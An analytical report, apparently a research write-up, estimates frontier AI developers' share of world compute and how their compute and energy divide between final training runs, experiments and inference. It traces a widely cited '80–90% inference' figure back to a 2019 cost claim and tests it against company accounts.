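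ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented foreign chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is a weak reason, since chips in one Malaysian data centre can train a model together however far away the engineers are. A cap based on where chips are located would treat this rented compute differently from a cap based on the developer's nationality.

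If every chip available to China were used for frontier AI, the developers' share would rise from 38% to about 56%. The real increase must be much smaller, because Chinese companies also run recommender systems, cloud services and many smaller models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. This also suggests a smaller increase, although revenue is a rough guide to compute when prices differ.

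### Growth in 2026

The five frontier developers' share of all chips sold was already rising in 2025, from about 22% to 31%. Epoch AI's median estimates of their compute at the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so their compute roughly quadrupled during the year, while the world's stock of chips tripled.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since expanded quickly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that its compute spending is quadrupling each year. Part of the money comes from revenue. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Lenders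 are willing to cover much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's plans, which pays for more than 1 GW of Google's chips and 1.43 GW of data centre capacity.

Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put each company at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports over 10 GW in the United States, but that is capacity the company has secured. It had about a fifth as much running at the end of 2025.

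Some of the growth in individual developers' compute comes from other developers in the group. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceXAI had previously used that compute, so the deal raised Anthropic's total but not the combined total of the five developers.

Global AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute during 2026 and the other three developers grow at the same rate as the world total, the five will have about 48% of the world's AI compute at the end of the year. This projection is rough and depends mostly on the assumed fourfold growth. OpenAI's compute grew at that rate in 2024 and 2025, and in May Epoch AI expected the same growth for both companies.

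Epoch AI argues that the leading developers could take most AI compute within a few years. In its illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than the industry. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

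The argument assumes that other users will give up compute to frontier developers. Many have long contracts for their chips, and demand for open-weight models may be surging too. The hourly price of AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI wrote, which suggests that frontier developers are bidding against other customers for compute. When a developer outbids another customer for an existing chip, the developer's share of AI compute rises but electricity demand hardly changes. If a cap later frees the chip, the outbid customer is an obvious candidate to take it.

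## Checking published percentages for training and inference

The five frontier developers had about 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Many reports divide AI's compute or energy between training and inference, but they disagree too widely for any one of them to be a reliable guide to how much of the developers' compute went to training. Training's share is as low as 10% in one report and more than half in another, and neither figure is specifically about frontier developers.

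Before using a percentage like this, it helps to check what it is a share of, what unit it is in, which year it describes, and where it originally came from.

The total used to calculate a percentage matters. Google's engineers found that training took about 40% of the energy the company used for machine learning. Slides by Patterson (2023) present the same split as under 6% for training and under 9% for inference, because they use all of Google's energy as the total. The unit matters too. In the Halden example, development took 50% of the chip time but 70% of the electricity. The year matters because ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, and earlier figures describe an industry with hardly any chatbot users. The origin matters because authors often copy percentages from each other, and the unit or the total can change along the way.

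### The 80 to 90% claim

Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) put inference at 80–90% of AI's energy use in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a report for the United Nations University's Institute for Water, Environment and Health (UNU-INWEH). They also estimate that AI used about 93 TWh in 2025, so training of every kind would have used 9 to 19 TWh.

The UN cites a single paper for its percentage. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much electricity 30 language models need to answer a prompt, using the models' response times and the likely power of their servers. It does not estimate training energy, so its results cannot show how energy divides between training and inference. The percentage comes from the paper's introduction, which attributes "up to 90%" of a model's lifecycle energy to inference. That is a weaker claim than the UN's because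 it gives a maximum instead of a range and covers the life of one model instead of all AI.

Jegham and colleagues in turn cite two sources. One is CodeCarbon, a software tool for estimating the emissions of a training run, which is unlikely to provide an industry-wide share. The other is the 2023 journal version of a paper on the energy needed for a single inference. In the 2021 version, *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo write that inference accounts for up to 90% of "the costs". They mean money, and their source is a 2020 online talk by Amazon's cloud business on reducing the cost of inference.

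Amazon had been making this claim for at least a year. When it began selling its G4 servers in September 2019, it said that "according to customers" inference could represent up to 90% of the operating costs of machine learning. That March, Nvidia and Amazon had announced the servers, which use an Nvidia chip designed for inference. AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called inference "the big market" at the announcement. The article also gives an estimate that inference takes 80 to 90% of the cost of machine learning at scale, which seems to be the earliest appearance of the full range.

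Neither company explained how it got its number. At best, the original figure describes what Amazon's and Nvidia's customers were paying for in 2019, and it comes from two companies launching a product for inference. At the time, a typical cloud customer probably trained a fairly small model occasionally and ran it all day.

Researchers helped spread the claim. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) and *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) both repeat it without the word "cost" and cite a 2019 article by Leopold, the journalist who wrote the AIwire piece. The cited article is probably that piece or another version of it.

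| Year | Source | Inference's share | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | AIwire, on Nvidia's event | 80–90% | Cost of machine learning at scale |
| September 2019 | Amazon, citing customers | Up to 90% | Operating costs of machine learning |
| 2021 | *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* | 80–90% | Machine learning "workload" |
| 2021 | Desislavov and colleagues | Up to 90% | Costs |
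| 2022 | *Great Power, Great Responsibility* | 80% or more | AI's demand for computing |
| 2025 | Jegham and colleagues | Up to 90% | One model's lifecycle energy |
| 2026 | Aczel and colleagues | 80–90% | All the energy AI uses |

*How a statement about cost became a statement about energy.*

The same few numbers keep circulating partly because researchers long paid little attention to inference. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) reports that a review of 98 papers that modelled AI's energy use between 2015 and 2022 found only 17 that treated inference separately.

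The 80–90% figure for inference is poorly sourced, but it is quite plausible for one model's lifecycle if training means only the final run. Halden spends 5% of its chip time on final training runs and 50% on serving users. Without its experiments, inference accounts for 91% of the chip time and 81% of the electricity. Aczel and colleagues' own estimates are 383 GWh a year for ChatGPT's text prompts and about 60 GWh for training GPT-4, so inference would be 86% of the two combined.

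The calculation gets this result only because it leaves out the experiments and unreleased models. With those included, inference is 50% of Halden's chip time. Training's share can look even smaller when the inference is hypothetical. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* cites a calculation by Chien and colleagues in which language models answer as many requests as a search engine. Inference then needs 1,386 times the energy of training GPT-3, which would reduce training's share to less than 0.1%.

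It is hard to believe that inference uses 80–90% of all AI energy. Developers' own accounts show that much more than the remaining 10–20% of their compute goes to development. If the five frontier developers used just half of their compute for development, that would be 19% of the world's AI compute, which is nearly all of the 10–20% that Aczel and colleagues leave for training and would allow very little training by anyone else.

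### Forecasts of inference overtaking training

The consulting firm McKinsey expects inference to make up more than half of AI compute by 2030. *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* includes a chart with the numbers behind this forecast, and *The future AI workload*, also from McKinsey, gives the totals for all data centres.

| Demand worldwide | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
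| AI inference | 20.9 GW | 93.3 GW |
| AI training | 23.1 GW | 62.2 GW |
| All data centres | 82.3 GW | 219.0 GW |
| Inference as a share of AI | 47.5% | 60% |
| Training as a share of all data centres | 28% | 28% |

*McKinsey's forecast in gigawatts, with the shares that follow from it.*

McKinsey projects that inference will grow by 35% a year and training by 22%. If both grow steadily, inference catches up with training in 2026, which is sooner than "by 2030" suggests.

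McKinsey's forecast also has demand from training rising by 39 GW in five years, about a third of all the growth in AI demand, while training's share of data centre demand stays the same. These figures give electricity suppliers little reason to dismiss limits on training, even if they read that inference is taking over.

McKinsey's text and chart don't match. The text puts inference at 30–40% of total data centre demand in 2030, but the chart works out to 43%, and the text is about US data centres while the chart covers the world. A larger concern is the AI total for 2025. McKinsey's 82.3 GW for all data centres is believable if it means capacity, because the IEA's 485 TWh is an average of 55 GW, or two-thirds of that. But McKinsey's 44 GW for AI is well above the 30 GW that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would together need at full power. McKinsey may be counting capacity that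 customers want but do not have yet, or may define AI more broadly. Either would affect the split between training and inference in ways that are hard to predict. McKinsey also cautions that the growth path of inference "remains uncertain".

The property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* puts AI at about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025, with training behind most of the demand, and says inference "could overtake" training in 2027. JLL expects AI to reach half of all workloads by 2030. Its main findings give no percentage for training, and "workloads" could mean power, floor space or computing work. Still, JLL's forecast date for inference overtaking training is within a year of the date implied by McKinsey's steady growth rates.

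Schneider Electric, which supplies electrical equipment to data centres, expects a much faster shift to inference than McKinsey does. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* reports Schneider's middle projection, in which inference makes up 85% of AI's computing load by 2028. At McKinsey's growth rates, the share would be about 55% that year.

### The two-thirds figure

Trade coverage in 2026 often says that inference makes up two-thirds of AI computing, as in Business Today's *AI's next phase to drive higher computing demand, not less, warns Deloitte* (2026). The number comes from the consulting firm Deloitte, which predicts in its 2026 technology outlook that inference will take roughly two-thirds of all compute that year, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025.

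Deloitte cites one source for all three numbers, the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025). Its author is Rodrigo Liang, the chief executive of SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the makers of chips designed for inference. Liang writes that training exceeded inference by about two to one in 2023, that an "emerging consensus" expects the two to be equal in 2025, and that inference will exceed training in 2026. The article gives no evidence for these claims, doesn't state what unit it is comparing, and gives no number for 2026. Deloitte seems to have produced the two-thirds figure for that year by continuing the sequence.

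Liang published the article on 3 January 2025, so even the figure for 2025 was a prediction. The article is also careless with units. It gives New York City's electricity use as 55 TWh a year and then as 10,000 GWh a day, which would be 3,650 TWh a year. It says that a rack of Nvidia chips uses up to 120 kilowatt-hours a day, but Spencer and Singh describe a current rack that would use that much in about an hour.

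Inference could still have reached two-thirds in 2026, but this chain of citations provides no evidence that it did. Deloitte's outlook also repeats an Nvidia estimate that post-training, in aggregate, uses 30 times as much compute as a model's original training. If that were right, training's share would be unlikely to fall so fast unless most post-training counted as inference. Deloitte describes post-training as a mixture of training and inference, but does not say how its percentages divide post-training between them.

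### What Google and Meta disclosed

The most careful measurement, and one of the oldest, is in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues added up the energy used by all the AI chips in Google's data centres, the servers and networks dedicated to those chips, and the energy ordinary processors used for inference, including cooling and other overheads. They did this for one week in April of each year from 2019 to 2021.

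In all three years, inference used about three-fifths of the energy for machine learning and training used the other two-fifths. The figures cover research, development and testing as well as finished products. Inference's share may be slightly too high, because Patterson and colleagues counted some processor time used by other software as inference.

The measurement passes all four tests, but Google has changed since it was made. Machine learning was then 10–15% of the company's energy use. Google used 15.4 TWh in 2020, so at the measured training share, training took between 0.6 and 0.9 TWh. Training GLaM, one of Google's largest language models at the time, took about 0.004% of the company's annual energy, or 0.6 GWh. That is around a thousandth of the energy Google used for training. Most of the rest presumably went to models for Google's other products and to research unrelated to frontier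 models.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Google DeepMind's training and research took about 40% of Google's capacity. The match with the older 40% figure, from 2019 to 2021, is probably a coincidence, because that figure covers every team at Google that trained a model and the recent estimate covers only DeepMind.

Meta's disclosure, also from 2022, uses different categories and a different unit. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024) reports a 10:20:70 split between experimentation, training and inference, measured by the power capacity of Meta's AI infrastructure. Google's figures include research and development, so its 40% for training should be compared with the 30% for Meta's experimentation and training together, not with the 20% for training alone.

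Capacity is also different from energy, but if Meta's capacity was proportional to its number of chips, the power ratios worked out earlier can convert one into the other. If a chip draws 1.25 times as much power in training as in inference, 30% of the capacity becomes 35% of the energy. The low and high ratios give 28% and 50%. Google's 40% is well within that range, so the two companies may have divided their energy in nearly the same way.

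Meta's split is no better as a guide to a frontier developer today. *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (2020) describes the company's training systems and concentrates on recommendation models. These models run whenever any of billions of people opens a feed, so they need a great deal of inference. The computing used for training at Facebook, as Meta was then called, also more than quadrupled over 18 months, so a fixed ratio from those years may not have lasted long even at Meta. By late 2025, Epoch AI was attributing about half of Meta's running AI chips to its frontier lab, which did not exist when the company published the split.

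### What remains after matching the scopes

| Figure | Scope | Unit | Year | Source type | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference 80–90% (Aczel and colleagues) | All AI; originally cloud customers | Energy; originally cost | Published 2026; originally 2019 | UN report repeating a sales claim | Very low |
| Inference 47.5% (McKinsey) | All AI, world | GW of data centre demand | 2025 | Consultant's model | Fair, but the AI total looks too high |
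| Inference 60% (McKinsey) | All AI, world | GW of data centre demand | 2030 | Consultant's forecast | Low |
| Training leads, inference may pass it in 2027 (JLL) | AI in data centres, world | "Workloads" | 2025 and 2027 | Property company's forecast | Low to fair |
| Inference two-thirds (Deloitte) | All AI | Compute, undefined | 2026 | Prediction from a chip seller's article | Very low |
| Inference 85% (Schneider Electric) | All AI | Computing load | 2028 | Equipment supplier's forecast | Low |
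| Inference 60% (Patterson and colleagues) | Machine learning at Google | Measured energy with overheads | 2019–2021 | Company measurement | High for those years, poor for today |
| Inference 70% (Meta) | Meta's AI infrastructure | Power capacity | Published 2022 | Company disclosure | Good for its time, poor for today |

*Published figures for inference and how far to trust them.*

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Google's and Meta's figures are close once Meta's experiments count as training. McKinsey and JLL both put training slightly or somewhat ahead of inference in 2025 and expect inference to pass it within two years. Liang's "emerging consensus" of equal shares in 2025 also fits their estimates, though it adds no evidence.

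Whether the UNU-INWEH and McKinsey estimates conflict depends on what UNU-INWEH's 80–90% figure for inference measures. If it is a share of one model's lifecycle, with only the final run counted as training, it is compatible with inference being half of all AI compute, as Halden shows. But Aczel and colleagues present it as a share of all AI energy, which contradicts McKinsey's estimate. The difference between energy and capacity cannot explain the contradiction. For training to use 52.5% of capacity, as McKinsey estimates, but only 10–20% of energy, a chip in training would have to draw between a tenth and a quarter as much power as one in inference, and the lowest plausible ratio is 0.9.

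Estimates also differ on how much of the world's data centre use is AI. Aczel and colleagues put it at about 20% of electricity in 2025, JLL at a quarter of workloads, the IEA at 32% of electricity, and McKinsey at 53% of demand in gigawatts. The choice of estimate affects any figure for training as a share of all data centres. For 2025, McKinsey's figures put that share at 28%, JLL's imply between an eighth and a quarter, and Aczel and colleagues' imply 2–4%.

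Predictions for 2028 also differ widely, at 55% and 85%. They depend on guesses about how many people will use AI and how long models will run for each answer.

McKinsey's training share for 2025 may be too high. Applying it to the IEA's 155 TWh gives about 81 TWh for training. The five frontier developers used only 50 to 60 TWh in total, including serving users. If half of that was development, everyone else would have used over 50 TWh for training, which is more than half of their electricity. That seems high for a group that includes recommender systems and companies running open-weight models that somebody else trained.

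A rough alternative is to assume that frontier developers used half of their compute for development and everyone else used 30–40%, as Meta and Google once did. Training would then have been 38–44% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Both assumptions could be well off, but the result is more believable than either 10% or 52.5%. Frontier developers would account for roughly half of that training compute, or 19% of the world total. This 19% depends entirely on the first assumption.

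## Dividing a developer's compute between final training runs, other research and serving users

Company accounts suggest that frontier developers used more than half of their compute for development in 2025, so the estimate that development uses 19% of the world's AI compute is too low. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent 60–65% of their 2025 compute budgets on development, and final training runs probably accounted for about a tenth of that development spending. These are shares of spending, so they need some adjustment before they apply to electricity.

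### What the developers spent

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, which puts development at 74% of the total. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread its research costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years and doubled the research figure. This assumption has little effect on development's share, which would be 69% without the doubling and 77% if the costs were spread over three years.

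Audited accounts give firmer figures for 2025. Zitron (2026) reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $17.2 billion that year. This included $10.59 billion for research and development (R&D), $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", which is the cost of delivering products to customers, and $0.53 billion for sales and marketing. Zitron thinks the R&D charge is most likely for training models. If the cost of revenue is inference, R&D made up 64% of the two combined. OpenAI's total R&D expense of $19.18 billion would be a worse guide to compute spending because it includes researchers' pay.

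The Microsoft bill leaves out any compute OpenAI rented elsewhere. OpenAI's cost of revenue may also include payments other than chip rent, such as a share of its sales paid to Microsoft. If that share were a fifth of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in revenue, inference would come to only $3.4 billion and development's share would be about three-quarters.

OpenAI seems to be shifting slowly towards serving users. Total R&D expense, including pay, made up 75% of combined R&D and cost of revenue in 2024, and 72% in 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) relays figures from The Information of $8.6 billion for R&D and $3.5 billion for cost of revenue, most of it inference, which puts R&D at 71%. These percentages overstate development's share of compute, since pay falls mainly on the R&D side, but they suggest that this share is not falling fast.

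Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so development took 60% of the two combined. The development figure is Anthropic's spending on training its models, as reported by The Information. Epoch AI inferred the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue. The numbers date from December 2025, before the year had ended.

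Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, helps check the $6.8 billion total for 2025. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on an amended version of the filing, compute and infrastructure cost $4.38 billion in the first nine months of 2025. That would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is between the $2.0 billion Anthropic spent in the third quarter and the $3.3 billion it spent in the first quarter of 2026.

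The filing also covers the first half of 2026, when Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Serving customers therefore cost less than $3.0 billion. R&D took more than two-thirds if these were the only two categories, but its share could be somewhat lower if some compute went to other uses, such as models doing office work for Anthropic's own staff.

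This is surprising, because Anthropic's sales had grown rapidly. Revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, so serving customers cost at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in 2025. Anthropic may have learned to run its models much more cheaply, or the 2025 margin may have included costs that the 2026 estimate leaves out. Revenue is also an awkward measure because, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when customers buy Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut under sales and marketing.

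MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Both spent far more on development than on inference, mainly because they had few paying customers. Z.ai had $27 million of revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $183 million on development compute.

| Company and period | Development compute | Inference compute | Development's share |
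|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Microsoft bill) | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3.0 billion | more than 50%, perhaps over 67% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

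*Spending on compute, from Epoch AI, Zitron and Downing.*

### What the bills leave out

Companies can record the cost of serving free users as part of delivering the product or as marketing, since free users may later pay. The choice makes little difference for OpenAI's Microsoft bill, because moving the entire sales and marketing charge into inference lowers development's share only from 64% to 62%. It would matter more if OpenAI recorded some free use under R&D, which is consistent with the published totals.

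Free users could matter more for Anthropic, because a gross margin may cover only the cost of serving paying customers, which would leave some inference out of the 2025 estimate. The filing limits how much could be missing. If spending in the last quarter of 2025 was between that of the quarters before and after it, the year's total was between $6.4 billion and $7.7 billion. If $4.1 billion of that went to development and the rest to inference, development's share was between 53% and 64%.

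The bills also leave out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this compute was significant in 2024, though perhaps less than OpenAI's own inference. If it was half as much as OpenAI's inference, including it would lower development's share from 74% to 65% in 2024 and from 64% to 54% in 2025. The estimate of OpenAI's total compute also leaves it out, so the two figures are consistent.

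A developer's spending can also be divided differently from its computing time, because the price of an hour on the same chip varies. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than usual, about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill. If short-term compute cost 50% more per chip-hour and serving customers took a third of the spending, development would have taken the other 67%. Development's share of the chip-hours would have been 73% if Anthropic served customers entirely on short-term chips, or 60% if it served them entirely on chips with ordinary contracts.

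Chip-hours then have to be converted to electricity. Electricity is a small part of the cost of renting a chip. An H100 that draws 1.1 kW on average uses about 9 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while renting it costs around $2. A developer that finds chips at half the price can therefore double its electricity use without spending more on compute.

### How much goes to final training runs

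A cap that covers only final training runs would affect a much smaller part of development. Company accounts do not separate these runs from experiments, so Denain and Wu estimate what it cost to train each released model, add up the costs, and divide by the company's spending on development compute. For most models they use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

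Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second, utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assume Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections. They put utilisation at 15–35% for pre-training and fine-tuning, and the hourly price at $1.50 to $3.00.

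GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, shows how the formula works. Epoch AI estimates that training it took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The geometric mean, a sensible midpoint for a range this wide, is 2.2 × 10²⁵. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at 23% utilisation it completes about 8.2 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. The run would take 27 million chip-hours and cost $58 million at $2.12 an hour.

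For GPT-4.5, a much larger model, Epoch AI has better evidence about the chips than about the number of operations. It estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The midpoints, 63,000 chips and 122 days, give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million.

| Model | Midpoint used | Cost |
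|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 185 million chip-hours | $392 million |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations | $58 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 1 × 10²⁵ operations | $26 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations | $8 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 10% of GPT-4o | $6 million |
| Reasoning models, o1 to o3 preview | 5% of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | $4 million |
| Total | | $494 million |

*A recalculation of OpenAI's final training runs from the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, with Denain and Wu's range for utilisation.*

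Using the midpoints, final training runs cost 9.9% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on development, close to Denain and Wu's figure of 9.6%. GPT-4.5 accounts for four-fifths of that cost, so the percentage depends mostly on how large that run was. If the number of chips, the duration and the price vary independently within Epoch AI's ranges, there is a 90% chance that GPT-4.5 cost between $170 million and $900 million, which would put final training runs at roughly 5–20% of development spending.

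The estimated shares for the Chinese companies are 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Utilisation and price depend more on the chips and the market than on the model, so each simulation applies the same values to every model. Errors in them therefore do not cancel out when the costs are added up. Uncertainty about these two inputs alone could make the true share half or twice the central estimate, or about 6–25% for Z.ai and 11–45% for MiniMax.

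MiniMax's figure is the least certain because so much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million of the $141 million MiniMax spent on development compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. This is roughly a lower bound, because the $141 million still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

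The $141 million may be too low. It covers the four quarters to September 2025, but Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's accounts gives $142 million for the last three alone. If MiniMax spent at the same rate in the other quarter, the four-quarter total would be about $189 million, and final runs would be 17% of it. Z.ai's total is probably also too low, because it covers only computing services bought from other companies and not hardware that Z.ai owns. Including that hardware would reduce final runs' 12.3% share of Z.ai's total.

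Two other choices could raise or lower the results. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The lower range makes that stage about three times as expensive. They also compare each period's spending with models released one quarter later, to allow for the time between training and release. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, or grows about 32% a quarter, so comparing the same models with spending from one quarter later would lower OpenAI's ratio by about 25%.

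The data cover only three companies, and only OpenAI is a frontier developer. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from what has already worked elsewhere. MiniMax may be an example, since Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, but the share Z.ai spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. If Denain and Wu are right, frontier developers would tend to spend a smaller share on final runs than other companies do. A tenth is a reasonable central estimate for frontier developers, though the evidence comes from one company in one year. At that ratio, OpenAI's final runs in 2025 would have cost over $1 billion, about as much as 2.7 runs the size of GPT-4.5.

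### Why training and inference might stay comparable

Development took between 60% and 74% of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that neither training nor inference should become ten times as large as the other, even as AI gains users, because each can partly substitute for the other.

The argument starts from the apparent coincidence that a training run took nearly as much compute as a year of OpenAI's inference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models of the time on around 10 trillion tokens. Each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, because training also has to work backwards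 through the model to adjust it, so a training run took as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI thinks developers have a reason to keep the amounts of compute they use for training and inference close. They can train a small model on extra data, which takes more compute at first but reduces the compute needed for every answer. They can also use more inference compute to get better results from a given model, by having it reason at length or try a problem many times. As a rule of thumb, ten times the training compute allows a developer to cut inference compute to a tenth without users noticing a difference in quality.

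Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Increasing training to 10 units lets it cut inference to 10 without losing quality, so the total falls from 101 to 20. A developer that uses far more compute for training than for inference can likewise reduce its total by training less and using more inference. Reaching a given level of quality takes the least total compute when the two amounts are about equal.

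The exchange rate need not be one to one. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that multiplying training by 10^β allows the developer to divide inference by 10^α. Moving a distance x along this trade-off changes the total to

T × 10^(βx) + I × 10^(−αx)

If T and I already minimize total compute, a small change in x cannot reduce the total, so the slope of the total at x = 0 must be zero. This gives βT = αI, and training's share of the total is α ÷ (α + β). For example, if ten times the training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of a hundred, then β is 1, α is 2, and training should get two-thirds of the total. A developer with 300 units split evenly could move to about 189 for training and 95 for inference, and get the same quality with a total of about 283.

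Epoch AI takes its evidence on exchange rates from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which estimates how far each technique can shift compute between training and inference. Applying the formula to those estimates gives a rough idea of the expected shares.

| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
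| Pruning, or removing less useful connections | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| Searching ahead in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Many attempts, when checking them is expensive | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Many attempts, when checking them is cheap | 3 | 6 | 67% |

*Spans are in factors of ten, so 2 means a factor of 100. The implied shares treat each technique's exchange rate as constant across its whole span.*

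These shares are compatible with the companies' accounts, but the match is weaker than it looks. The theory covers the compute used to train the model that customers use, which corresponds most closely to a final training run. OpenAI's final runs cost about $0.48 billion in 2024 and inference cost $1.8 billion, so final runs were 21% of their combined cost. If all development counts as training, training's share rises to 74%. Experiments can reduce the cost of both training and inference, and the theory does not specify how much a developer should spend on them. It supports the claim that training and inference stay within a factor of ten of each other, but it doesn't determine whether development's share should be 40% or 70%.

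Epoch AI lists other reasons the balance could shift. Developers may have already used up the techniques that reduce inference compute, in which case it would grow with the number of users. They also have to guess how popular a model will be before they train it. When use is growing several-fold a year, a developer that trains for next year's customers will use a lot of compute for training relative to the number of customers it has now. Much slower growth would probably increase inference's share, even if nothing else changed.

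The trade-off also means that a cap on training could increase a developer's total compute. By the rule of thumb, a developer that had to cut training compute from 10 units to 1 could keep the same quality by increasing inference from 10 to 100, which would raise its total from 20 to 101. Few customers would pay for that much extra inference, and the trade-off would stop holding at some point, but a smaller shift in the same direction is plausible. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects the measures it reports on its own AI development, including how it allocates compute, to shift if developers coordinated to slow the frontier.

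### Checking inference from the energy of a prompt

Another way to estimate the energy used for inference is to multiply the energy per prompt by the number of prompts. In 2025, Altman put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, and Google put a median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours. Ritchie assumes 10 billion text queries a day across all chatbots. That would be a high estimate for ChatGPT alone, because Sacra puts its weekly users at just over 1 billion in August 2026, and each would have to send about ten prompts every day.

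Even so, the total is small. Ten billion prompts a day at 0.34 watt-hours each use 3.4 GWh, an average of 0.14 GW. At Google's figure per prompt, they use 0.10 GW. Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's text prompts use 383 GWh a year, an average of 0.04 GW.

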